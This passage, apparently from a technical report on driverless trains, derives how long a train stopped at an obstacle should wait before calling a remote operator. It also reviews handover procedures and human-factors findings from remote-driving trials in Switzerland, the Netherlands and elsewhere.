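The waiting cost may also change during the stop. The derivation still holds if c is the cost at that moment, so a train should call the operator sooner if other trains are queuing behind it.

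### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 90% of obstacles are transient and leave at a constant rate, after 20 seconds on average, and that the other 10% never leave. A second of waiting costs 1 and a call costs 100. The probability that the obstacle is still there after t seconds is

S(t) = 0.9·e^(−t/20) + 0.1

and the clearance rate is

h(t) = 0.045·e^(−t/20) / S(t)

Setting h equal to c/K = 0.01 gives e^(−t/20) = 1/36, and so t = 20·ln 36, or about 72 seconds.

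| Time limit | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of calls | Total | Stops that lead to a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20 s | 13.4 | 43.1 | 56.5 | 43% |
| 40 s | 19.6 | 22.2 | 41.7 | 22% |
| 72 s | 24.7 | 12.5 | 37.2 | 12.5% |
| 100 s | 27.9 | 10.6 | 38.5 | 10.6% |
| 300 s | 48.0 | 10.0 | 58.0 | 10% |

When the train stops, the obstacle has a 10% chance of being persistent. If it is still there after 20 seconds, the chance is 23%, and after 72 seconds, the best time limit, it is 80%. With that limit, four in five calls to the operator are about an obstacle that needs someone to act.

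Any limit between 50 and 100 seconds has a cost at most 5% higher than the best one, so a railway can choose a sensible limit without precise figures. Setting the limit too short raises the cost more than setting it too long. A limit 52 seconds too short adds 19 to the cost of an average stop, while one 28 seconds too long adds about 1.

The same steps give a general formula for a mixture of this type:

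τ = m·ln[(q/p)·(K/(c·m) − 1)]

Here m is the average stay of the transient obstacles, q is the share of all stops caused by transient obstacles, and p is the share caused by persistent ones. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the train should call the remote operator at once. Doubling the cost of waiting lowers the best limit from 72 to 52 seconds, and doubling the cost of a call instead raises it to 88 seconds.

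If c doubles at 60 seconds because the next train pulls up behind, the best limit is exactly 60 seconds, since waiting is worthwhile only until then.

The example does not include the hold time. A 10-second hold time adds 10 seconds to every stay and moves the best limit to about 82 seconds.

### When nobody knows how long obstacles stay

A railway new to driverless operation has no records for estimating S(t). It can still set a reasonable limit using only the two costs, by having the train call the operator once the wait has cost as much as a call would. In the example, this limit is 100 seconds.

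This break-even rule never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. Someone who knew T in advance would either wait for the obstacle to leave, at a cost of c·T, or call at once, at a cost of K, and would choose whichever was cheaper. There are two cases:

1. The obstacle leaves before the limit, K/c. The train pays c·T, which is less than K, so waiting was also the best choice in hindsight.
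2. The obstacle outlasts the limit. The train has spent K on waiting and then spends another K on the call, or 2K in total. With hindsight it would have called at once and paid K.

No other fixed limit has a better guarantee, because with any limit the obstacle might leave just after the train calls. If the limit is shorter than K/c, the wait and the call together cost more than twice as much as the short wait that would have been enough. If it is longer, the wait alone costs more than K, so the wait and the call together cost more than twice as much as calling immediately.

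Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair without knowing how many more days there will be to ski. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, trace the guarantee of at most twice the best cost to work from 1988. Choosing the limit at random from a suitable distribution lowers the guarantee to about 1.58 times the best cost, on average. Random limits would be of little use to a railway, because the guarantee protects against obstacles that always leave at the worst moment, and the train would be harder to test.

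In the worked example, the break-even rule costs 38.5 per stop, against 37.2 for the best limit. Complete knowledge of how long obstacles stay would therefore save only about 3%. The rule does well partly because the example suits it, but it is still a good starting point for the first months of a service.

Kim and Fan also show why an average stay is a poor basis for a limit. They imagine a skier who will ski for one day with a probability of 80% and for five days with a probability of 20%, when a pair of skis costs as much as three days' rental. The cheapest plan is to rent on the first day and buy if there is a second, at an average cost of 1.6 days' rental. The average of 1.8 days' skiing suggests renting throughout, which would cost 1.8 days' rental on average. The best limit therefore depends on how the stays are distributed, and a railway that logs only the average length of its stops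 would lose this information.

The best time limit also depends on the objective. In *Average-Case Competitive Analyses for Ski-Rental Problems*, Fujiwara and Iwama study constant clearance rates but minimise the average ratio between the loss incurred and the smallest loss possible in hindsight. They also find that one should never call if the average stay is shorter than the break-even time. If it is longer, they recommend waiting a while before calling. For an average stay of 200 seconds and a break-even time of 100, their formula gives a limit of about 50 seconds, whereas minimising expected loss means calling at once. The average loss per stop is equivalent to 122 seconds of waiting with the 50-second limit and 100 seconds with an immediate call.

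The difference arises because an immediate call produces a very high ratio when the obstacle would have left after one second, even though little money is involved. A railway pays the actual costs, so expected cost is the better measure for it.

Once some data exist, a railway can move away from the break-even limit gradually. Kim and Fan propose calculating the best limit from the estimated distribution but keeping it within a range around the break-even point. If the range runs from half to twice the break-even time, or 50 to 200 seconds in the example, a stop can never cost more than three times what the best choice in hindsight would have cost, however wrong the estimate is. The 72-second limit falls inside this range. If the data are good, the railway still gets most of the benefit of using them.

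### Learning from the logs

Every stop adds data on how long obstacles stay, but the time limit cuts some of these measurements short. When a train calls an operator after 60 seconds, the log records that the obstacle stayed for at least 60 seconds, but not how much longer it would have stayed. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If an analyst leaves out the censored stops, the data will include only obstacles that left by themselves, and the railway will wrongly conclude that it rarely needs operators.

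The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Each time an obstacle leaves, the estimator multiplies the running estimate of S by the share of stops still in progress that continued. Suppose a railway has logged ten stops (these figures are also invented). In six of them the obstacle left, after 5, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 50 seconds. Two ended in a call after 30 seconds, at a place with a short limit, and two ended in a call after 60.

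| Time of clearance | Stops still in progress | Share that continued | Estimate of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 10 s | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 15 s | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 25 s | 7 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 40 s | 4 | 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 50 s | 3 | 2/3 | 0.30 |

An estimated 30% of obstacles stay longer than 50 seconds. Leaving out the four that led to calls to the operator would give 0%. Assuming that all four stayed longer than 50 seconds would give 40%, which may be too high because the two at the place with the 30-second limit might well have left between 30 and 50 seconds.

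The analyst can use S to calculate the total cost of each possible limit and choose the limit with the lowest total. This method is more stable than estimating the clearance rate at a single moment, but ten stops are far too few for it. With c = 1 and K = 100, the lowest total cost is at 50 seconds only because the last recorded clearance happened at that time.

Data from 100 stops would already be useful. If the obstacle never cleared in 10 of them, the true share of persistent obstacles is probably between 4% and 16%. With the other figures from the worked example, the best limit is then between 61 and 91 seconds. If the true share is 10%, a limit at either end of that range costs less than 2% more than the best limit.

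The estimator assumes that a stop cut short would have continued much like the others. This assumption fails if operators watch the live video and step in early whenever they see a fallen tree. They would then be cutting short the stops where the obstacle was not going to clear by itself, and the analysis would underestimate how long obstacles stay on the track. The log should therefore record why each wait ended.

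The logs also contain no data on waits beyond the longest limit in use. If every train calls the operator after 60 seconds, the logs can't show whether 90 would be better, however many stops they cover. The easiest solution is to keep recording after the call. The train has to wait for the operator anyway, and its sensors can record whether the obstacle leaves in the meantime. If operators take half a minute to release a train, the railway gets data on clearance up to 90 seconds without making any train wait longer.

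The log should use the same hold time as the wait clock. Otherwise, if the detector briefly loses a branch that is still on the track, the log will show two short stays, each ending as if the branch had left.

### Different limits for different places

The best time limit varies from place to place because costs and obstacles differ, though a single limit for a whole network would be simpler. The general formula shows how much the best limit varies. The figures below are invented, and a call costs 100 throughout.

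| Situation | Transient share | Average stay of transient obstacles | Waiting cost per second | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet branch line | 90% | 20 s | 0.5 | 88 s |
| Open main line | 90% | 20 s | 1 | 72 s |
| Main line with trains close behind | 90% | 20 s | 2 | 52 s |
| Tunnel | 90% | 20 s | 3 | 36 s |
| Level crossing | 70% | 10 s | 2 | 22 s |
| Pasture with livestock | 95% | 120 s | 1 | Call at once |

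Nearly all the sheep in the pasture leave by themselves, but they take two minutes on average. Waiting that long is worse than calling the operator, and the sheep's clearance rate is never high enough to make waiting worthwhile. A high share of transient obstacles justifies a long limit only if those obstacles also leave quickly.

At a level crossing, a car normally either drives off within seconds or is stuck, so the time limit should be short. Another reason for a short limit, not included in the table, is that a stuck car may also block a train on the other track. The report that the train sends when it stops should allow the control centre to hold other trains before an operator has looked at the obstacle.

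A train standing at a platform can open its doors, so its passengers won't be trapped and waiting mainly causes delay. Waiting just short of the platform is much worse, because passengers may climb down onto the track. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2020) notes that passengers are more likely to get out near a station or in a town, where they can see another way to complete their journey. At Lewisham, the first passenger to climb down was on a train stopped just outside the station. Limits should therefore be shorter on the approach to a station than in it, although a person on the track calls for an immediate response in both places.

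In a tunnel, the air may get worse and passengers cannot see why the train has stopped. RAIB describes two incidents on the London Underground in which passengers believed they were in danger and became more alarmed when nobody made an announcement. A train without staff could at least play an announcement as soon as it stops. The limit might change during the stop, since a train that loses power or air conditioning on a hot day should call the remote operator immediately.

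Identifying the obstacle would help more than locating it. If the software in the worked example could always tell a deer from a tree, the train would wait for every deer and call the operator immediately for every tree. The average cost would be 28 instead of 37. Real software will sometimes mistake a tree for a deer, so the train needs a time limit even when the software reports a deer. Without one, it could wait indefinitely for a tree to move.

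If the software recognises every transient obstacle correctly but mistakes one tree in ten for an animal, the best limit for obstacles classified as animals is 118 seconds and the average cost is about 29. Even an imperfect classifier therefore brings most of the benefit. Assuming that it never mistakes an animal for a tree is optimistic, but that error would only cause an unnecessary call.

### Safety and the permitted range

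The formula measures passengers on a live track and a minute of an operator's time in the same unit, and an obvious objection is that a railway should not trade safety against delay. British law supports this objection. Companies must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and Gilmartin, in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, warns that it is very hard to justify a saving that makes safety worse. The formula also works with averages. A stop that ends like the one at Lewisham is so rare that it would barely change c, and a railway could get an acceptable-looking number by leaving it out.

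The usual reply is to set the range of permitted limits with a hazard analysis, then use the cost model to choose within that range. The analysis would start with the dangers of a longer limit. An injured person may lie unseen in front of the train, so an obstacle that may be a person should have a limit of zero or close to it. Passengers may also lose patience and get out. A very short limit is dangerous too, because operators who answer hundreds of pointless calls may start to release trains without looking properly.

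The second step is easy in the worked example because the cost has a single minimum, at 72 seconds. If the hazard analysis permits any limit up to five minutes, the railway chooses 72 seconds. If it permits at most 45 seconds, the railway chooses 45, and the average cost of a stop rises from 37 to 40. The safety requirement therefore adds the equivalent of three seconds of delay per stop, which few railways would object to.

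The two steps overlap, however, because somebody still has to decide where the range ends. The risk that passengers climb out doesn't jump at a particular minute, so choosing five minutes over six means judging how much delay or operator time a small reduction in risk is worth. The British test makes this judgement explicit. Under ORR's guidance on what is reasonably practicable, which covers cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion, a company may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ORR has since withdrawn its separate guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and notes that decision-makers already use the guidance from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body.

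Delay and safety should not count equally, as the objection holds, but they can still be weighed against each other. The conflict between them is also fairly mild when setting the time limit, because the train stands still while it waits, and both the cost model and the evidence on stranded passengers support calling the remote operator within a couple of minutes.

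## Transferring control to the remote operator and back

When the time limit runs out, the train calls the control centre and cannot move until a person decides that it may. If any of the steps between that call and the return to automatic running fails, the train should stay where it is and somebody should know that it is stuck. The brakes hold the train in place, but making sure that somebody knows takes more design.

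### The transfer step by step

The illustrative sequence below applies to a train that has stopped for an obstacle. Many of its conditions come from Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2023), a set of proposals for later projects to test and refine.

| Step | What must be true before the transfer continues | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The control centre has confirmed that it received the call | The train repeats the call, and the control centre's own timer raises the alarm if no call gets through |
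| Acceptance | One named operator, qualified for the train and the line, has taken the call | The call goes to another operator and then to a supervisor |
| Video and train data | The picture is live, and the operator knows which train it comes from, where the train is and which way it faces | The operator may not release the train, and staff go to it |
| Standstill | The train measures a speed of zero and the brakes hold it | The train brakes, and the automation keeps control |
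| Change of mode | The onboard computer has recorded the operator as the only person in control | The old mode stays in force and the brakes stay on |
| Operator's action | The obstacle has gone, is harmless, or lies behind the whole train | The train stops again and the operator chooses another action |
| Return to automatic running | The automation has passed its checks and a supervisor is responsible for the train | The operator keeps control |

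One named operator has to accept each handover, because if a call rings at six desks, each operator may expect a colleague to answer it. Europe's Rail is also concerned that operators will take trains they are not qualified to drive, since trains look alike from a remote desk, where each is only a name in a list. In its concept, the onboard computer checks the operator's qualifications before the handover.

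On the remote operator's screen, a frozen image of an empty track looks exactly like live video. The operator's desk therefore reports the age of the latest image to the train, and the onboard computer adds the time since that report to get the delay it assumes. If the reports stop, the assumed delay keeps growing, and a moving train has to slow down and eventually stop.

The operator also has to know where the train is. Rappo, Wyss and Napoli (2025), in *Results of remotely controlled shunting*, describe Swiss trials in which a satellite-based map at the operator's desk showed the direction of travel only while the locomotive was moving, so it would not show the direction of a stopped train. They warn that the operator and the traffic controller may misunderstand each other about the vehicle's position or direction. They recommend a live track plan that marks both the vehicle and the direction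 of the operator's view.

Europe's Rail allows a handoff while the train is moving. The operator's desk works out the highest speed that the operator's qualifications allow, and the onboard computer lowers it if visibility is poor or the video is late. The train then slows to that speed before the operator gets control. The train must stand still only when the new driver is standing beside the track or when it has to change direction. A train at an obstacle has already stopped, so requiring standstill there adds no delay and makes the speed calculation unnecessary. The speed measurement should confirm the standstill, because a slow roll is hard to see on video. The Swiss drivers could not feel the locomotive move, and Rappo and colleagues recommend a speed display in tenths of a kilometre per hour, partly so that operators notice unintended rolling.

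### Four states and one button

Europe's Rail describes the operator's relationship to a train with four states.

| State | What the operator has | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved | Nothing | None |
| Observing | Position, speed, grade of automation and the name of whoever is in control | None |
| Monitoring | Also video, sound, alarms and data from the train's systems, plus the horn and the brakes | Answering the train's requests for help |
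| Controlling | All the driving controls | Sole responsibility for the train |

A button on the desk switches between the last three states. A push moves the operator up one state, and a long push moves them down. If another person already controls the train, the push only sends a request. That person can grant it with a push, or refuse it with a long push or by ignoring it for long enough. If the automation is driving, the operator takes control without asking, because the train has probably run into difficulty and is holding up traffic.

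Reviewers objected that one push was too easy to make by accident, and suggested a double push or separate buttons. The partners could not agree on a solution. They renamed the action a "safe push" and left the details to later research on human factors.

After a push, ATO stays engaged and the operator does not yet control traction and brakes. The obstacle detection can still stop the train at any time, so the operator starts in roughly the position of a remote GoA2 driver. To drive by hand, the operator must then disengage ATO. This works well if the obstacle has gone. If the detector still reports one by mistake, the operator has control of a train that will not move, and the use case gives no way to override a single detection.

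The European documents also differ on who lets a train continue past an obstacle. In the perception use cases of Thiyagarajan and colleagues, the incident manager confirms that it may continue, while in the remote-driving use cases, a remote driver takes control. Either arrangement could work, but a railway has to choose one. Otherwise, the driver and the manager may each wait for the other.

### How the formal model represents the exchange

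Funke divides the control centre's work between a supervisor and an operator. The supervisor follows the general status of the trains, resolves their problems and can assign a train to an operator. The operator monitors that one train and can drive it. Sequence diagrams show the order of exchanges between the supervisor, the operator, a train driver and the onboard systems.

Each procedure has explicit start and end conditions. For example, before a driver boards an automated train to drive it manually, the train must be standing still under ATO or remote control, with an external override switch turned off. The procedure ends with the driver on board and the train in a manual state. Further diagrams show the changes between manual driving and remote operation, and from remote operation to GoA4.

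Funke offers all this to illustrate the method. The report describes the modelling process but not the model itself, and nobody has verified the examples. Drawing them was still useful. A draft state machine for engaging ATO showed that specifications still need a warning for people near a locomotive that is about to move. A mock-up of the driver's display showed that remote operation needs a symbol that nobody can confuse with the ATO symbol.

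Funke also compared the freight model with two European specifications, one for GoA3 and GoA4 and one for remote driving. Neither describes in detail how a supervisor hands a train to an operator, and the GoA3 and GoA4 specification does not say how remote operators prove their identity. Acceptance by a named person is therefore one of the least developed parts of the transfer, even though every later step depends on knowing who accepted the train.

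### The second clock

The wait for an answer needs its own timer, which starts when the call goes out. If nobody is monitoring the train, a "lost alarm policy", as Europe's Rail calls it, determines where the call goes. The control centre could forward it to a supervisor, to an operator with little to do, or to everyone who is not already controlling a train. For now, Europe's Rail assumes that every train has a supervisor who remains responsible until an operator takes over. It mentions a timeout for handovers between drivers but does not specify its length.

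To use invented figures, a railway could set the answer clock so that the call rings at one operator's desk for 20 seconds, then at every free desk for another 40, and then goes to the supervisor. If nobody has answered after three minutes, the control centre sends staff to the train, as it would if an operator had looked and asked for help. With the 72-second time limit from the worked example, staff would set off just over four minutes after the train stopped. The SkyTrain evidence suggested that about ten minutes are available for this.

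Cars have much less time to hand over control. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and their distance automatically while the driver attends to something else. When such a car approaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand started before it begins to do so. If there is a severe failure, it may begin at once. At 60 km/h, the highest speed the first version of the regulation allowed, a car covers 167 m in ten seconds.

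A train at an obstacle has already stopped safely by the time it calls the remote operator, whereas an automated car has to keep driving towards the situation it cannot handle while it waits for someone to take over. An unanswered call from the train causes delay and frustration, but becomes dangerous only after many minutes, unless somebody is lying hurt in front of the train or there is a fire.

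When automatic train operation fails on a moving train, the handover is closer to that of an automated car. In Europe's Rail's use case for this fault, the train coasts while it calls for a driver, and brakes to a standstill if nobody takes over within a maximum time. A supervisor who has seen the alarm can let it coast for longer. Coasting is acceptable because train protection and obstacle detection are still working. Setting the maximum time to zero would stop the train immediately, which Europe's Rail treats as the conservative setting.

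### What the operator can do

Once the operator has the picture, there are six main choices.

| Choice | Control needed | Who moves the train | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | None | Nobody | The operator may forget the train |
| Sound the horn | None | Nobody | Works only on people and animals |
| Confirm a false alarm | Approval | ATO | The detector may still report the object |
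| Permit slow movement | Approval | ATO, at walking pace | The automation must be working |
| Drive remotely | Full | The operator | Needs good video and a steady data link throughout |
| Send staff | None | Nobody until staff arrive | Slow |

The system has to treat waiting as a decision. In the six-state timer described earlier, both clocks pause when an operator accepts the call, so an operator who gives a herd of cows more time needs a reminder, perhaps after two minutes. Without one, the operator has to remember the train, and the signallers at Lewisham went on expecting their problem to resolve itself for a long time.

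Europe's Rail suggests that if an operator watching several trains sounds the horn without selecting one, all of the trains should sound their horns. It calls this an exploratory proposal, and residents near the other trains may object to the noise.

Sending staff takes longest, but they can clear the track and could also move the train. Europe's Rail foresees an emergency manager standing near the train and using a tablet or smartphone to move it at walking pace. This would help when the cameras cannot show whether a wheel will clear a branch.

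Confirming a false alarm and permitting slow movement are forms of remote assistance that the European set of operator states does not support well. An operator who is monitoring can stop the train but cannot release it, and one who takes control becomes responsible for driving it. An additional state for approving a single movement would fill this gap.

### Assistance or remote driving

Remote assistance needs the data link only while the operator looks and approves, and a half-second delay doesn't matter while the train is stationary. Once the train moves, the automation still watches the track and reacts faster than a remote driver watching video. In the Dutch trial, the automation reacted in about one second. If a remote driver needs two seconds to notice something and brake, and the link adds 0.75 seconds, a train with the same brakes would stop from 5 km/h in just over 2 m under automation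 and about 5 m under remote driving. From 30 km/h, the distances would be 40 m and 55 m.

The operator's approval to move the train has to expire. If the message is delayed in the network for 20 seconds, somebody may have stepped onto the track by the time it arrives. The operator should therefore approve a particular image, and the onboard computer should reject the approval if that image is more than a few seconds old.

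Remote driving is necessary when the automation has failed, because the operator then has no working system to assist. It also lets the operator back the train away from an obstacle. However, it occupies the operator fully and depends constantly on the data link.

In several of its use cases for failures, Europe's Rail has the remote driver take over only the functions that have failed. At an ordinary obstacle stop, the train has braked correctly and nothing has failed, so only a decision is missing. By the same principle, the operator should make that decision and leave the driving to ATO. Assistance is therefore the better default for blocked tracks, with remote driving as the fallback for faults.

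Whichever method the railway chooses, the operator should not have to rely on the sensors that caused the stop. Europe's Rail cites a requirement from an earlier specification that the camera for remote driving be independent of the perception system, so that a failure of one does not disable the other. Funke considers the matter unsettled and wants a closer study of how the choice affects reliability and availability. The case for an independent camera is fairly strong for false alarms. If the software mistakes dirt on a lens for an obstacle, the image from that lens gives the operator poor evidence for overruling the software.

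### What the remote-driving trials measured

The most detailed figures come from the Swiss trials. In February and March 2024, 24 train drivers at a desk in Zurich-Oerlikon controlled a locomotive in a shunting yard several kilometres away, over the public 4G and 5G networks. Three large screens gave a panoramic view, and a smaller one showed the area just in front of the buffers. The drivers worked through twelve scenarios, such as stopping for a signal, a buffer stop, or a high-visibility vest on a stop sign that represented a person on the track. A driver and a supervisor on the locomotive could step in at any time.

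The drivers completed most tasks, with success rates of 91% to 97% for several of them, including stopping at a buffer stop and approaching another vehicle. The main exception was detecting a drag shoe, a metal wedge that staff place on a rail to stop vehicles from rolling. Drivers noticed it in time in only about a quarter of the runs by day and 17% at night. This was partly because of low picture quality. Red signals sometimes appeared white on the screens, and at night separate lights merged into one.

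Rappo and colleagues conclude that shunting at up to 30 km/h is manageable if the operator can recognise signals, points and obstacles at least 100 m away. That distance seems reasonable, because with the reaction times assumed above and the brakes of the Dutch passenger train, a remotely driven train would stop from 30 km/h in about 55 m, or in about 86 m on slippery rails with half the deceleration. In the trial, however, drivers could not always recognise objects on camera from 100 m away. They recognised the imitation person from as far as 192 m, but one driver saw the drag shoe only at about 9 m. To stop within 9 m, the train could travel at no more than about 8 km/h, so an operator driving past debris would have a small margin at walking pace and none at 30 km/h.

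The report's summary gives an average delay of about 500 milliseconds, with extremes of around 300 and 750, but a later chapter gives a range of 500 to 750 and a target of at most 500. The drivers noticed the delay and adapted to it. Rappo and colleagues consider a steady delay essential, because an operator can allow for half a second if the delay stays constant.

These results probably make the handoff look better than it would be in practice. The locomotive pulled no wagons, so it responded to the brakes sooner than a freight train would. Each driver also began a run rested, briefed and ready at the desk, after one or two training runs. An operator who answers a call from a blocked train first has to work out what is going on. Remote control was also slower than driving from the cab, by as much as half according to some drivers.

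The Dutch railway NS has tried driving a regional passenger train remotely. According to Europe's Rail's *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026), engineers equipped the train to send video and train data to the control centre and receive commands, and NS drivers then drove it remotely in realistic stabling work. The drivers completed questionnaires about workload, safety, the information they needed and motion sickness. Motion sickness was worth including because a remote driver sees movement without feeling it.

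### Delay and a lost link

Europe's Rail bases its proposals on experience with drone pilots, who do not notice a delay of 100 milliseconds and find 200 milliseconds slightly uncomfortable. Above 500 milliseconds, steering takes nearly all their attention. The Swiss drivers coped with delays that long, perhaps because they did not have to steer and the locomotive was moving slowly.

The proposed remedy is to lower the train's maximum speed as the delay grows. The train may run at its normal top speed until the delay reaches a first threshold, after which the limit falls steadily. Past a critical delay, the operator must acknowledge an alarm at regular intervals and may drive only very slowly, so that people on the track have time to get out of the way. If the operator does not acknowledge the alarm, the train makes an emergency stop. Europe's Rail does not specify the thresholds.

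Commands can also arrive late, so each one carries an expiry time, and new commands constantly replace old ones. If the newest command the train has received expires, the train brakes and waits until the link recovers or a driver climbs aboard.

The Swiss locomotive had a simpler rule. If the connection was down for more than a second, the locomotive cut traction and sounded an alarm in the cab. If the connection did not return within three seconds, the locomotive braked. At 30 km/h, a locomotive rolls about 25 m in three seconds, which is a quarter of the recommended sighting distance. If the connection did return in time, traction resumed immediately. That was acceptable in a trial with a driver in the cab, but a train beside an obstacle should wait for a new command, because the operator could not see the track during the gap.

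The effect of losing the link depends on when it fails. If it fails before the operator has made a decision, the train remains stopped. If it fails during remote driving, the train stops in a new place, possibly with its front past the obstacle and its rear not yet past it. The automation may be able to continue from there, but Europe's Rail requires a fully functional link before a remote driver can return a train to automatic running. The train is then stuck until the link recovers or somebody reaches it. Operators should therefore check the connection's strength before they move the train, and railways should know where on their lines it is weak.

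### Keeping one person in control

Only one person may control a train at a time. When a driver on the train asks for a remote driver and several accept, the first to confirm is assigned the train, and the others receive a refusal stating that a handover is already under way. The controlling driver may not watch any other train. The driver must also periodically operate a button, pedal or other control to show that they are still paying attention. If the driver does not react to a reminder, the train stops and alerts a supervisor.

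The rule that silence counts as refusal causes a problem when a link fails. Suppose operator A loses the connection to a train while driving it, and operator B, who has a working connection, requests control. A's desk cannot respond, so the request times out and A officially remains in control of a train that A cannot reach. In this situation, a timeout should release the train to B, provided the train is stationary.

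A's desk might then reconnect with its lever still set to traction and send a new command, which has not expired. Computer engineers deal with similar problems by numbering each period of control. If A's period is number 7 and B's is number 8, the train ignores every command marked 7 once it has accepted B. The European use cases do not include such a number, but it would be easy to add.

Europe's Rail treats brakes as a special case and allows an operator who is only monitoring to apply them, which takes control away from the person driving. The partners reasoned that if the driver has not noticed someone on the track, asking for permission might lead to a death. Some of them saw the rule as an intrusion on the driver's responsibility, particularly if the person watching is not a trained driver, and a mistaken stop on a steep climb can disrupt traffic badly. Letting several people stop a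 train is safe as long as only one can start it, and on balance the proposal is right for obstacles because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a collision.

### Returning to automatic running

To give a train back, the operator makes a long push on the same button. The onboard computer then checks that:

- the sensors and the software that evaluates them are working
- the sensors can see far enough for automatic running
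- ATO has the data for the journey
- a person will receive any alarm that needs one.

If the checks succeed, the computer engages ATO and the operator's responsibility ends. A supervisor takes over and receives video of the track ahead. If the checks fail, for example because no supervisor is assigned, the operator stays in control. The use case for this transfer back to ATO has a title that describes the opposite transfer, from the automation to the driver. Funke proposes adding a rule that a train may run at GoA3 or GoA4 only while remote operation is available, so that it never sets off without a remote operator to call.

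None of these checks concerns the obstacle, and the automation could resume too early once the track appears clear. Suppose the operator has sent two people to drag a branch off the line. When they pull it away and step back, the sensors detect no obstacle. The onboard computer could then lift the restriction by itself under the release rule in the perception use cases, just as the two people return for the smaller pieces. The call must therefore stay latched until the staff tell the operator that they are clear of the track. The staff should also be able to hold the train themselves. Europe's Rail proposes a button beside the cab door that locks the train while a driver climbs in or out, and the same button could protect people working in front of the train.

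Reviewers of the use cases asked whether engaging ATO should automatically return responsibility to the train, which would save the operator one action. The partners kept the two steps separate for the first prototypes because merging them would make it less obvious who is responsible. Keeping them separate also helps at an obstacle, because the operator can let ATO drive the train slowly past a branch and still be in control if something catches.

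The forward sensors can no longer detect the branch once the front of the train has passed it. If the operator returned control at that moment, ATO would detect a clear line ahead and accelerate before most of the carriages had passed the branch. A train 200 m long takes almost two and a half minutes to pass a fixed point at 5 km/h. The low speed limit should therefore stay in force until the rear of the train is clear, which the onboard computer can determine from the train's length and the distance it has covered.

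## What the remote operator has to judge

The operator may never have looked at the train before the call arrives. The train has been standing for a minute or so, the front camera shows a stretch of track, and the operator has to decide whether the train can safely move. The transfer checks make sure that the picture is live and that one person is responsible, but that person can still misread the picture.

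### The first seconds after a call

Remote operators respond to calls instead of watching trains continuously, because people are poor at continuous monitoring. Conference slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2019) describe humans as "badly suited" to monitoring an automated system and taking over in an emergency. In *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, Naumann and Brandenburger report that monitoring an automated train from the cab has unfavourable effects on drivers' workload, fatigue and performance. They propose an on-call operator who, between calls, plans, talks to colleagues and follows the traffic in the area. But this operator starts each call knowing little about the train.

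In *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026) tested how much people grasp when a call comes in. In an online experiment, 160 people, including 28 working train drivers, each received eight calls. After each call, they watched a ten-second video of an operator's workplace and had to find the reason for the call within the first five seconds, in the camera view, the train's readings or a message window. The screen then went blank and they reported what they had found. On average, they identified 5.3 of the eight reasons.

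Half the participants heard only a warning tone. For the other half, the call also directed their attention to the critical part of the scene, which made the odds of finding the reason 2.18 times as high. At the average success rate in this experiment, that is roughly the difference between 58% and 75%. During half of the session, participants worked on a visual search task between calls. This cut their odds of finding the reason by about a third, although they remembered more about the rest of the scene. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the task kept people engaged but made it harder to switch to the call.

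The train drivers were no better than the others at finding the reason, though a group of 28 is too small to rule out a modest advantage. The result is probably too pessimistic for an obstacle call, because an operator whose train has already stopped can take much longer than five seconds. Showing the operator where the problem is should still help, for example by outlining the detected object on the video.

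### What is hard to see on video

Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter (2026) report in *Analyses of all data collected during the tests* that dirt sometimes blocked the cameras on the Dutch test train. The wipers could clean the glass in front of some cameras, but the camera at the coupler had no cleaning mechanism. Dirt on that camera is a problem because the higher cameras may not show an obstacle close to the train. Albers and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring how dirty the cameras are.

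In *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations*, Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues (2025) evaluated the Swiss shunting trial. Drivers overlooked the drag shoe and had trouble determining exactly where in the yard the locomotive was. They also felt that the work took more effort than on board. Dreßler and colleagues attribute this mainly to what drivers could see, and less to missing movement and sound. The drivers particularly liked the extra picture of the area around the buffers.

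DLR, Alstom and the Technical University of Berlin tried a much simpler workplace, a tablet with a video window and touch controls. *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control* (Naumann and Adam, 2025) describes three tests, with 36 participants in total, on a model railway, a test track and a public line. On the test track, 13 people drove a real train from the cab, the passenger compartment, the trackside and a control centre about a kilometre away. On a workload scale where 100 is ideal, they gave the control centre 110 and the other positions 103 to 105. They also found it especially hard to understand the situation from the control centre. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, few were train drivers, and the video from the train was often late or interrupted.

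Adam and Naumann (2025) give more detail on the public line in *Performance and usability testing of a tablet based train remote control*. Ten railway staff drove at up to 40 km/h, first from the cab and then from the passenger compartment. They controlled the train reasonably well, stopping within 5 m of the target in 16 of 20 runs. But all ten found the video too small, six said it was too small to give an overview, and five had difficulty reading signals. Six preferred the telephoto picture and one preferred the wide-angle. The test probably understates the difficulty, because participants looked out of the window in 11 of the 20 runs.

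In a Swedish study, *Remote train driving from the driver's perspective* (2025), 15 licensed drivers drove a small battery-powered train on a 700 m track from both the cab and a remote desk, in varying order. They said speed, braking distance and depth were harder to judge from the desk, and most preferred the cab. Training only partly solves this. Trainees in the Dutch project learned basic remote driving quickly but still had trouble with distances, braking and awareness of the situation, according to Europe's Rail's *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026). Europe's Rail's *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) reports that the safety driver in the Dutch remote-driving trial had to intervene for safety reasons only once, because of a problem recognising signals.

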